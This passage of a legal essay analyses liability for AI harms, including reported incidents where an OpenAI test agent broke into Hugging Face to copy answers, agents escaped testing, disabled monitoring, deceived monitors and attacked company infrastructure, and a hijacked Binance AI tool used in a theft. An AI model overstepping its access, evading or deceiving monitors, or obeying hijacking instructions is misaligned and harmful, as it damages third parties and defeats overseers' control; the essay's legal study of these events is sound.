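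### Ayres and Balkin's proposal

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think courts should judge AI systems by objective standards and stop looking for intentions the systems do not have. One such standard would presume that a system intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Others would require reasonable care or impose strict liability. Under each standard, the people and companies that design, deploy or use the system would be responsible for it. Their central argument is that people should not owe others less care because they have replaced a human with a machine.

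The argument is persuasive for the Hugging Face incident. Suppose OpenAI had hired a human security tester who left the exercise and broke into another company to copy the answers. The tester's eagerness to finish the task would not excuse the break-in. A court that compared the agent's conduct with a human tester's could reach the same result without asking what the agent, or anyone at OpenAI, had intended.

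One objection to an objective standard is that the requirement of intent also protects people who have done little wrong. A traveller might ask an agent for the cheapest hotel in Lisbon, and the agent might guess the web address of a page meant for hotel staff and open it. If the laws against hacking used an objective standard, the traveller could face prosecution because a reasonable person would not have opened that page. The American rule that a public figure suing for defamation must prove knowledge or recklessness exists to protect free speech, and an objective test would weaken that protection.

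The objection is strong against changing criminal law in this way but much weaker against a duty to compensate. The traveller might reasonably owe the hotel the cost of changing its passwords without deserving a criminal record. But leaving criminal law unchanged means prosecutors have no suitable offence when a developer runs a dangerous agent recklessly. A legislature would have to create that offence, because judges cannot drop the word "intentionally" from a statute.

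### A hijacked agent and the Binance theft

Sometimes a person intends the harm but uses someone else's AI system to cause it. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, November 2026) reports that the FBI held North Korea responsible. Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, which was one of Binance's own. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

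The theft is easy to attribute to the hackers, who intended it and controlled the tool, which was in effect theirs while they did. But a victim has little hope of collecting money from North Korean hackers, so lawyers would consider a claim against Binance, which deployed the tool. Suppose also that Binance had built the tool on an outside developer's model that was unusually willing to follow instructions from strangers.

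Treating the tool as Binance's representative would not help much, because an employee who takes orders from a thief is no longer doing the employer's work. The rule in *Rylands* has a similar gap because English courts usually excuse the keeper of a hazard when a stranger deliberately releases it.

Stolen vehicles offer a better comparison. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's Supreme Court held that a driver who had left the keys in her car was not liable when a thief injured someone with it. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the same court upheld a verdict against the owner of a truck whose driver had left it overnight, unlocked and with the key inside, in an area where theft was likely. A truck is also harder for a thief to drive safely. An AI tool that can help move billions of dollars, in an industry that North Korean hackers have targeted for years, is much more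 like the truck than the car.

Under this comparison, each company answers for its own carelessness and not for the theft. A court would ask Binance why the tool had so much access and whether a person had to approve large transfers. It would ask the developer whether it had tested the model against known methods of hijacking, such as hiding instructions in a document the model reads. Neither could escape liability just by pointing to the crime, because American courts generally do not let a criminal's act break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime made the precaution necessary.

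How much each company pays could then depend on where the victim sues. Suppose a victim loses $100 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the responsibility to the hackers, 20% to the exchange and 10% to the developer. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim recovers $30 million from the two companies. If defendants are jointly liable, the victim can collect the full $100 million from either company, so the developer might pay ten times its share and have to pursue the exchange for the difference. California has kept joint liability for financial losses, but many states have limited or abolished it.

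A customer of the exchange might avoid all of this by suing under the contract. If the exchange promised to return deposits on demand, it normally owes the customer those deposits no matter who took the coins. The exchange could then try to recover some of the money from the developer, although contracts between businesses often cap such claims at a small multiple of the fees paid.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer of a defective product cannot pay a victim less even if a third party, such as a hacker who exploited the product, also contributed to the damage. This would help a person whose hijacked agent deleted the family photos, but probably not a customer who lost cryptocurrency, because that loss is purely financial.

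## Suing over a danger before the injury happens

Most courts would reject a suit from someone who fears that next year's agents will shut down a hospital, because that person, unlike the victim of a hijacked agent, has no loss to sue over. Damages compensate for a loss, so a judge needs a victim and a loss that can be measured. Judges also distrust predictions, because a rule that let anyone sue over a feared accident would expose almost every new technology to lawsuits.

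The law sometimes allows suits before anyone is injured, depending largely on who is suing, whether the danger threatens the public, and whether the judge can issue an order instead of awarding money.

### Standing

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim to court. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff in a US federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that winning would remedy the injury.

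The Supreme Court read "imminent" strictly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers and journalists sued because they feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts, and some had flown abroad to talk in person instead. The Court held that the interception had to be "certainly impending", and that plaintiffs can't create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes found standing based on a "substantial risk" of harm.

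Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), whether people can sue over a risk of harm depends partly on the remedy they seek. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to businesses could claim damages, because the other 6,332 false alerts had stayed in the agency's files. The Court said that people at risk of future harm may still seek an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial enough. A model that misleads only its developer is similar to the alerts that were never sent, since its false statements have not reached anyone outside the company.

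State courts have their own rules on who can sue. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's attorney general can enforce it without showing that anyone lost anything. In 2004, voters limited private suits under the law to people who have lost money or property because of the practice.

### Nuisances that have not hurt anyone yet

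Public nuisance law first dealt with blocked roads and polluted rivers. In California, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The state can ask a court to order abatement, which requires whoever caused the nuisance to remove it or pay for its removal.

A court can act before anyone is hurt. In the 1970s a company buried toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Wilsonville, Illinois. Experts testified that the chemicals could explode, or escape if the ground sank. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste because it found future harm highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but would have required a lower probability when the possible harm is severe. His approach suits frontier AI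 risk very well, but it appears in a separate opinion, which is not binding.

A full trial can take years, so plaintiffs who fear an imminent harm usually ask for a temporary injunction first. California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. The stronger the plaintiff's case is on one factor, the less they have to show on the other.

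### One blocked account

A stalking case in April 2026 shows the kind of preventive order that a judge can grant easily. The plaintiff's account comes from *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (Doe, 2026), and no court has found it to be true. Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. OpenAI had banned his account in August 2025 after its safety system flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. OpenAI upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed that decision the next day. Police arrested the former boyfriend in January 2026 over bomb threats and an assault. A court found him unfit for trial, and in April another order released him because the state had been slow to move him from jail to a hospital.

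Doe asked the San Francisco Superior Court for five orders against OpenAI:

- keep the man off ChatGPT
- make sure that he has no new accounts
- tell Doe if he tries to get back in
- warn the police and other potential victims of any threat
- preserve his chat logs and hand them over to her

OpenAI agreed to suspend the account but did not commit to warning anyone. The court then issued a narrow order that kept the account blocked.

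Doe could name the person threatening her and produce his voicemails. Blocking one account burdened OpenAI very little, and anyone can check whether an account is blocked. The order did not require OpenAI to change how ChatGPT talks to other delusional users, which would have been much harder to specify and supervise. A month earlier, a Vermont judge had denied emergency motions from a man who wanted to stop OpenAI from altering its model (Vermont Superior Court, *Entry Regarding Motion*, 2026).

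### *California v. OpenAI*

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. He wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance because they put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state fears that agents could interfere with power grids and hospital systems (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Bonta also claims under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

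The main allegations come from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and no court has ruled on any of them.

- OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape from, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control.
- In the weeks before the break-in, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out.
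- It has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- Groups of experimental agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- It answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

The figure of 80 covers only losses of control during OpenAI's tests. The news article *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) describes tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, but these include many kinds of bad behaviour, such as attempts to avoid monitors. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

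California's case expressly includes model deception. Bonta writes that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October account of agents that disabled monitoring and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. These findings support the claim that OpenAI's safety promises were misleading. They may help the nuisance claim more, since it does not require anyone to have believed the model or lost money by it. The state can argue that a developer whose monitors are unreliable cannot show that its tests are contained, and that the public bears the risk. The nuisance claim may be the most direct way yet for a court to address a model that deceives only its developer.

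The state is asking for abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and, according to Boone, any profits OpenAI made from the practices. Barmann also mentions damages, but the complaint's title does not list them and the Unfair Competition Law does not provide for them. Penalties under that law are at most $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends, as in the Arkansas suit, on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. The injunction would probably matter more to the company.

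OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and the reports the company has published since July. Arguing that the challenge is widely recognised is a weak defence to liability because, as Learned Hand reasoned in *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry can be careless. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to call the next incident unforeseeable. The argument is stronger when applied to the remedy, since an order would restrain OpenAI while its competitors continued with the same problem.

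### How far public nuisance stretches

California has to show that OpenAI interfered with a right of the public. Harm to Hugging Face alone would not be enough, just as a burglary at one shop is not a public nuisance. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anything connected to the internet. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them. Other governments have made similarly broad arguments against opioid and oil companies, with mixed success.

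In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the opioid epidemic. The state's supreme court reversed this in 2021, holding that public nuisance does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product, partly because the company had no control over its pills after selling them. In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court held that a state product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims of this kind, which removed the basis for a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains. Even so, opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion in settlements. A legal theory that often loses on appeal can still change a company's behaviour if the company is unwilling to risk a jury verdict.

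California's courts have been more willing to allow such suits. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court upheld nuisance liability for three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing that it could poison children. They had to pay into a fund to make older houses safe, including houses where no child had fallen ill. The case later settled for $305 million. The decision binds the San Francisco trial court, and it helps Bonta because it treats removing a future danger as a proper use of nuisance law.

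That law fits OpenAI's experimental agents better than it fits pills or paint. The company ran the agents on its own systems and had not sold them to anyone, so it can't rely on the Oklahoma court's point about control, and its tests are closer to the waste dump in Wilsonville.

Climate cases are less encouraging. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked a federal judge to cap the emissions of five power companies. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they could not bring a federal nuisance claim because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to regulate those emissions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that judges lack an agency's scientific, economic and technological resources. Congress has not given any agency similar power over AI, so the main reason for the decision would not defeat an AI suit, but Ginsburg's point about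 judges would still apply. In 2023, Hawaii's Supreme Court let Honolulu's suit against oil companies proceed, but the city sought money for the effects of deceptive marketing, not a limit on emissions.

A nuisance suit is therefore most likely to succeed when one company controls the danger and a judge can order that company to contain it. It is much less likely to succeed when the danger comes from a whole industry and the judge would have to decide how much of that industry's activity a country should accept.

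### The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had asked the same court to do roughly that. Their suit is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, and it relies on the Unfair Competition Law, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, reports Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

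- building AI that improves itself
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Part of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a list of incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The rest is largely statements by the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction".

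To have standing, the nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property. A useful precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent staff time, by its own estimate 200 to 250 hours, responding to an insurer's policy on referring patients. California's Supreme Court held that this could count as a loss, as long as the association had not spent the time on the lawsuit itself. A group that had to divert staff to help families or schools deal with these companies' existing products might qualify. It would be harder for the group to show that work on superintelligence, which does not exist yet, has already caused it a loss.

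No statute forbids a company to develop superintelligence, so the plaintiffs argue that doing so is unlawful or unfair because it is a public nuisance. The executives' own warnings make it hard for the defendants to dismiss the danger as fantasy. Under Justice Ryan's approach, even a small chance of human extinction would justify an order. But a judge would have to base a finding about what these five companies will do next on a chief executive's personal estimate about the future of AI as a whole. Most judges would want better evidence, and nobody has reliable figures.

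An order would also be difficult to write, because a company must be able to tell from an injunction what it may not do, and "new AI models" could cover a security fix, a weather-forecasting model or a system ten times more capable than today's. A halt would cost the companies an enormous amount, which counts against a temporary order. Developers in China and elsewhere could carry on, so it might reduce the danger less than the plaintiffs hope.

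California judges can decline to issue orders under the Unfair Competition Law if a case would require them to decide complex economic policy that a legislature or agency could handle better. An appeals court did so in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute over how a health insurer paid doctors' groups. The defendants will probably cite that decision, and they can add that an AI bill is before Congress.

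The plaintiffs could answer that judges have managed complicated institutions before. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld an order that made California reduce its prison population to 137.5% of what the buildings were designed for. That is a fair reply to the objection that AI is too technical for courts, because judges can appoint experts to advise them. But the prison judges were enforcing a constitutional right and could count the prisoners, while there is no comparable number for judging whether an AI model is safe.

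### Narrower requests to stop development

Florida has asked for less than the nonprofits have. On 28 September 2026, it sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The state also wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to limit the chatbot's use of first-person language. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

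Florida argues that OpenAI has endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This is not quite fair, because a company can support rules for the whole industry without agreeing to be the only one bound, a distinction Pusateri made in reply. OpenAI had also recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause makes an urgent order look less necessary, but it is not a full substitute because OpenAI can end it whenever it likes.

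Claims Journal reports that the eight states that sued in October want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No judge could tell whether OpenAI had complied, because researchers have no accepted test for such alignment. An order to run dangerous tests only on machines without an internet connection would be far easier to check, and it would address what happened in July.

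Companies that slow down together also face a legal risk. A September 2026 lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A court-ordered pause would give them a partial defence, because each would be following a court order rather than an agreement with its rivals.

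### Preventive suits in the EU

European consumer groups can more easily sue before an injury happens. Under the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, approved organisations can seek an injunction against a breach of EU law that harms or may harm consumers, without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless. The AI Act is one of the laws they can enforce this way.

In a German case from May 2025, a consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU. Meta had announced that it would begin on 27 May. On 23 May the court refused to stop it, provisionally finding that Meta had a legitimate interest in the data and had given users a way to object. Although the group lost, it got a ruling on the substance of data protection law before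 the training began, which an American group would have struggled to get.

Regulators can go to court too. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts. X agreed within days to suspend use of the disputed data and later made the commitment permanent.

Both cases were about personal data, for which EU law has detailed rules. Fewer EU rules would support a suit over dangerous experiments, because the AI Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a company releases a system. A consumer group could use the Act to challenge tests only if they took place in real-world conditions. In Europe, an injunction like the one California wants would therefore have to rest on national tort law. German law lets people whose health or property is threatened seek an injunction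 without proving fault, but they must show a specific threat to themselves.

European judges also hesitate to set numerical targets for an industry. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeals court in The Hague cancelled the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, but found no scientific basis for requiring a specific percentage cut from one company.

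### Preventive suits in China

Article 1167 of China's Civil Code lets a person whose safety or property is in danger from a wrongful act demand that the danger be removed. Environmental groups can bring similar suits on the public's behalf. In 2017 Friends of Nature sued to stop a dam in Yunnan whose reservoir would have flooded the habitat of the endangered green peafowl. In 2020 a court in Kunming ordered construction to stop, before any flooding, and the Supreme People's Court later made the judgment a guiding case.

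Prosecutors have used public-interest suits against at least one company over its algorithms. In Hangzhou, they sued the operator of a short-video app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. Its recommendation system had also shown children's videos to a man who used the app to contact children and abused three of them. A 2021 settlement, which came after the abuse, protected other children by requiring the operator to change the app. The operator also agreed to apologise and pay 1.5 million yuan.

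No Chinese prosecutor appears to have sued over the risks of frontier AI. A prosecutor who wanted to act early might prefer to send a regulator a formal suggestion, which does not require proving in court that a disaster is likely.

### Why damages deter catastrophes poorly

If no court will intervene before an injury happens, the law has to rely on companies' fear of paying damages afterwards. That works for ordinary accidents but not for very large ones, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

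Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause and *A* the value of the company. The expected yearly cost to society is *p* × *L*. If *A* is smaller than *L*, the company's expected cost is at most *p* × *A*. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 trillion loss, and its developer is worth $200 billion. Society's expected cost is $2 billion a year, and the company's is at most $200 million, a tenth of that.

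Now suppose that a safeguard costs $500 million a year and removes three quarters of the risk. It saves society $1.5 billion a year but saves the company at most $150 million in expected damages, so the company's shareholders would lose money on it, even under strict liability with every victim winning in court. The worst disasters might also leave no court to award damages. Shavell described the general problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The company's managers may buy the safeguard anyway because they would prefer not to cause a disaster, but the law gives them only a tenth of the financial incentive it should.

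### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making companies pay for such risks in advance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have turned into a catastrophe. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that condition and base the amount on the uninsurable risk the company took. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models.

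In the example, society's expected cost is $2 billion a year, and the company avoids paying $1.8 billion of it. To cover that amount, the average award has to equal $1.8 billion divided by the chance that a near miss occurs and leads to a judgment in a given year.

| Yearly chance of a near miss that ends in a judgment | Punitive damages needed | Could a $200 billion company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18 billion | Yes |
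| 2% | $90 billion | Yes, with nearly half its value |
| 0.5% | $360 billion | No |

The bottom row shows why Weil adds compulsory insurance. An insurer that might have to pay $360 billion would inspect the developer's tests and charge more if they were careless, so the company would pay for the risk every year through its premiums.

The proposal would run into constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss caused $50 million of actual harm, an award of $90 billion would be 1,800 times as much. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But that case involved fraud, and a court would probably treat an honest developer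 more leniently.

Insurance may not be available either. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the insurance industry to cover. California and several other states also forbid insurance against punitive damages, because a wrongdoer whose insurer pays is hardly punished. Weil's scheme would need legislation on both points. Insurers could still cover part of the risk, which would give them a financial reason to examine the insured company's safeguards.

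A jury would also have to estimate how close a near miss came to disaster. If one expert put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the awards based on their estimates would differ by a factor of 100. Weil can fairly reply that ignoring the risk treats it as zero, which is surely too low.

The most important objection for model deception is that some disasters may happen without anyone noticing a near miss first. If a model hides its failed attempts from its developer, no one will sue until an attempt succeeds. Developers can also keep incidents quiet. Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and a company that expected a $90 billion judgment would be much more reluctant to do the same.

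## Which harms are easy to litigate and which are not

Nobody can sue over a near miss that a developer keeps quiet, however dangerous it was. Other harms bring a family and its lawyers to court within months. The difference has little to do with how serious the danger is. A harm is easy to litigate if it has five features:

1. An identifiable victim. A particular person or organisation can show that the harm happened to them.
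2. A measurable loss. A court can put a figure on the loss, or a statute does so.
3. A traceable cause. The claimant can connect the loss to something a particular defendant did.
4. Evidence within reach. The claimant already has the proof or can force the defendant to hand it over.
5. A plaintiff with reason to sue. Someone who has the right to sue expects to gain more than the case will cost.

Whether a harm leads to a lawsuit depends partly on whether a lawyer can expect to recover the cost of the case. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, often a third, and get nothing if they lose. Suppose a case against an AI company would cost a lawyer $300,000 and has a 30% chance of success. The lawyer breaks even only if the award would be at least $3 million, because 30% of a third of $3 million is $300,000. A jury might well award that much for a death, but not for a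 wrong answer that cost someone $2,000. A lawyer paid this way would not take the second case unless thousands of people could join it.

### Five cases compared

The table scores five cases from 0 (the feature is missing) to 2 (clearly present), assuming the victim or their family sues in the United States.

| Case | Victim | Loss | Cause | Evidence | Reason to sue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
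| A teenager's suicide after months of chatbot use | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| A fake sexual video of a private person | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| A hiring tool biased against older applicants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| An agent's break-in at another company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A model that hides its conduct from its developer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are rough. The lowest score in each row matters more than the total, because a claimant who cannot prove causation loses even if the other four features are present.

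The suicide cases score highest because families often find months of messages on the teenager's phone. Few other products leave such a full record of what they did. The victim of a fake video has the video but may not know who made it or with which tool. According to Jiang, the SPC created its injunction rule for these victims because they struggle to prove their claims, face high costs and lack places to complain.

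Rejected job applicants usually see only the rejection. They do have a reason to sue, since American discrimination law normally makes a losing employer pay the plaintiff's lawyers. Employment cases may have produced the clearest liability rules for AI, as Chelle and Ahmad think, but most applicants never learn enough to use them.

When an AI agent breaks into a system, the victim may not know it was harmed, as with Australia's Medicare portal, or may not know who was responsible, as with Hugging Face. A company in the same industry as the one responsible may also prefer a private apology to a lawsuit.

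### Proof of cause

American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own deliberate act, which broke the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the death. They made exceptions, such as for a hospital that had a duty to look after the patient. In California, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so a family does not have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. The chat logs show what the teenager read and when, but not whether the teenager would have lived without the chatbot.

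Lawyers may turn to statistics, as they do in cases about drugs and chemicals. If a product multiplies the rate of a harm by *R*, the share of cases among its users that the product caused is roughly

(*R* − 1) / *R*.

Suppose a study finds that heavy users of companion chatbots attempt suicide 1.5 times as often as similar non-users. The chatbots would then account for one in three attempts among those users, short of the "more likely than not" standard. If heavy users attempted suicide three times as often as non-users, the chatbots would account for two in three. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the federal appeals court in San Francisco required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. A good study of chatbots would be hard to do, because lonely or depressed people may be more likely to use them.

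In hiring cases, statistics can prove discrimination against a group without proving what happened to any one member. Suppose that 1,000 older and 1,000 younger applicants with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and that a screening tool passes 100 of the older ones and 200 of the younger ones. If the tool had treated both groups equally, it would have passed another 100 of the 900 older applicants it rejected. But each rejected older applicant had only about an 11% chance of being one of those 100. This is why a collective action like the one in *Mobley v. Workday* is useful to applicants.

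A different problem is that the victim may be unable to identify the intruding agent's developer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired in the plaintiff's direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not tell which hunter had fired it, so California's Supreme Court required each to prove that he had not. This rule would seldom help the victim of an AI agent, because both hunters had been careless, whereas most of the companies running agents at the time of a break-in would probably have done nothing wrong.

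### What people sue over

Assunção included a case in the 500 only if AI played a direct or materially significant part in it, and classified each one by hand. The three largest groups, which concern the legal profession, intellectual property and public authorities, together make up 39.4% of the total. Cases about the legal profession rose from 3 in 2021 to 32 in 2024, and intellectual property cases rose from fewer than five a year before 2022 to 27 in 2024.

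Precedents invented by AI are about the easiest of its failures for a court to handle, because the false citation is in the court's own file and the judge can punish the lawyer without waiting for anyone to sue. Some court cases involving AI concern no harm from it. For example, in *Ross v. United States* (2025), appeal judges in Washington, D.C. cited ChatGPT in their opinions on an animal cruelty case.

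Raghupathi, Saharia and Kulkarni (2025), in *Identifying Key Issues in Artificial Intelligence Litigation*, looked for American cases in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, using search terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm". They found 661 documents, removed 62 as irrelevant and 252 as duplicates, and analysed the remaining 347 cases. They describe the data as running through 2024, although they made their last search in December 2025.

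| Issue | Cases | Share of the 347 |
|---|---|---|
| Security failures and data breaches | 116 | 33.4% |
| Intellectual property | 61 | 17.6% |
| Exaggerated claims about AI | 59 | 17.0% |
| Criminal justice | 37 | 10.7% |
| Automation in employment | 33 | 9.5% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 31 | 8.9% |
| Platform accountability | 21 | 6.1% |
| Algorithmic bias | 19 | 5.5% |
| Government use of AI | 6 | 1.7% |

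The counts add up to 383, so some cases must appear under more than one heading. No heading covers agents that act outside their instructions or models that deceive their developers.

Lawsuit counts are weaker evidence of which problems are real than Raghupathi and colleagues assume when they contrast the 19 bias cases with the attention that AI ethics gives to fairness. Every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, so victims of a data breach are told that they have been harmed and by whom, while rejected applicants normally get no such notice. With more than a billion rejections at issue in *Mobley*, even a small bias could harm more people than most data breaches do.

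Counts by country are less reliable. *AI Disputes Monitor*, a dashboard that the consultancy J.S. Held built from public sources, puts 93% of AI cases in the United States, with many in California, New York and Illinois. It also reports growth of 56.5% a year over five years, which would be about a ninefold increase.

The 93% share of cases from the United States probably reflects where public records are easiest to find. American complaints are usually public from the day of filing, and the GW Ethical Tech Initiative's *DAIL*, a database at George Washington University, collects cases from that point even if no judge ever publishes a decision. Chinese courts publish only some of their judgments. They closed 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, 25.6% more than the year before, according to *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026). Not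 all of these involved AI, but the figure suggests that a count with only 7% of its cases outside the United States is missing many.

### Access to evidence in three systems

A patient who took a dangerous dose on a health chatbot's advice has a transcript and a hospital record, but the company has the tests, error reports and staff messages. How much of the company's material the patient can get depends on the country.

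In the United States, the patient must first file a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible. Discovery is then very broad. In the copyright suits against OpenAI by *The New York Times* and others, Law360 reported orders in November 2025 for 20 million user logs and for messages between OpenAI's lawyers about deleted training data. In March 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

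Even with such broad powers, a party has to know what to ask for. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the judge to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their articles (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If a federal judge finds that a company destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company.

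The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives the patient less evidence but makes defect and causation easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, such as poisoning after bad advice on doses.

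Even if the company discloses everything, the material may be too technical for the patient to use as proof. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient has excessive difficulty proving them but shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. A breach of a mandatory safety rule that protects against the same risk also creates a presumption of defect, though the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet.

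In China, access depends on the type of claim. The SPC Opinions' demand for training records covers only copyright cases, so it does not cover the patient's claim. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told 安 that the demand was the document's biggest breakthrough because it lets courts see inside the black box.

The patient would have to rely on a more general rule, which Cheng Zijiao (2026) describes in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, published in the *Beijing News*. If a party withholds documents or electronic data without good reason, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence is unfavourable to the party withholding it. Cheng thinks the rule's value will depend on how firmly judges apply it, which is fair, since "may" gives them a lot of discretion.

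The patient would probably do best under the EU directive, because a company that fails to disclose evidence can lose on the question of whether its product was defective. American discovery is better at finding unexpected evidence, such as a message in which an engineer warned about doses. None of the three systems helps much if a model has misled its own developer. The raw logs may record what the model did, but the developer may not have noticed it, and an outsider would have no reason to ask for them.

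### *The New York Times v. OpenAI* and the cost of delay

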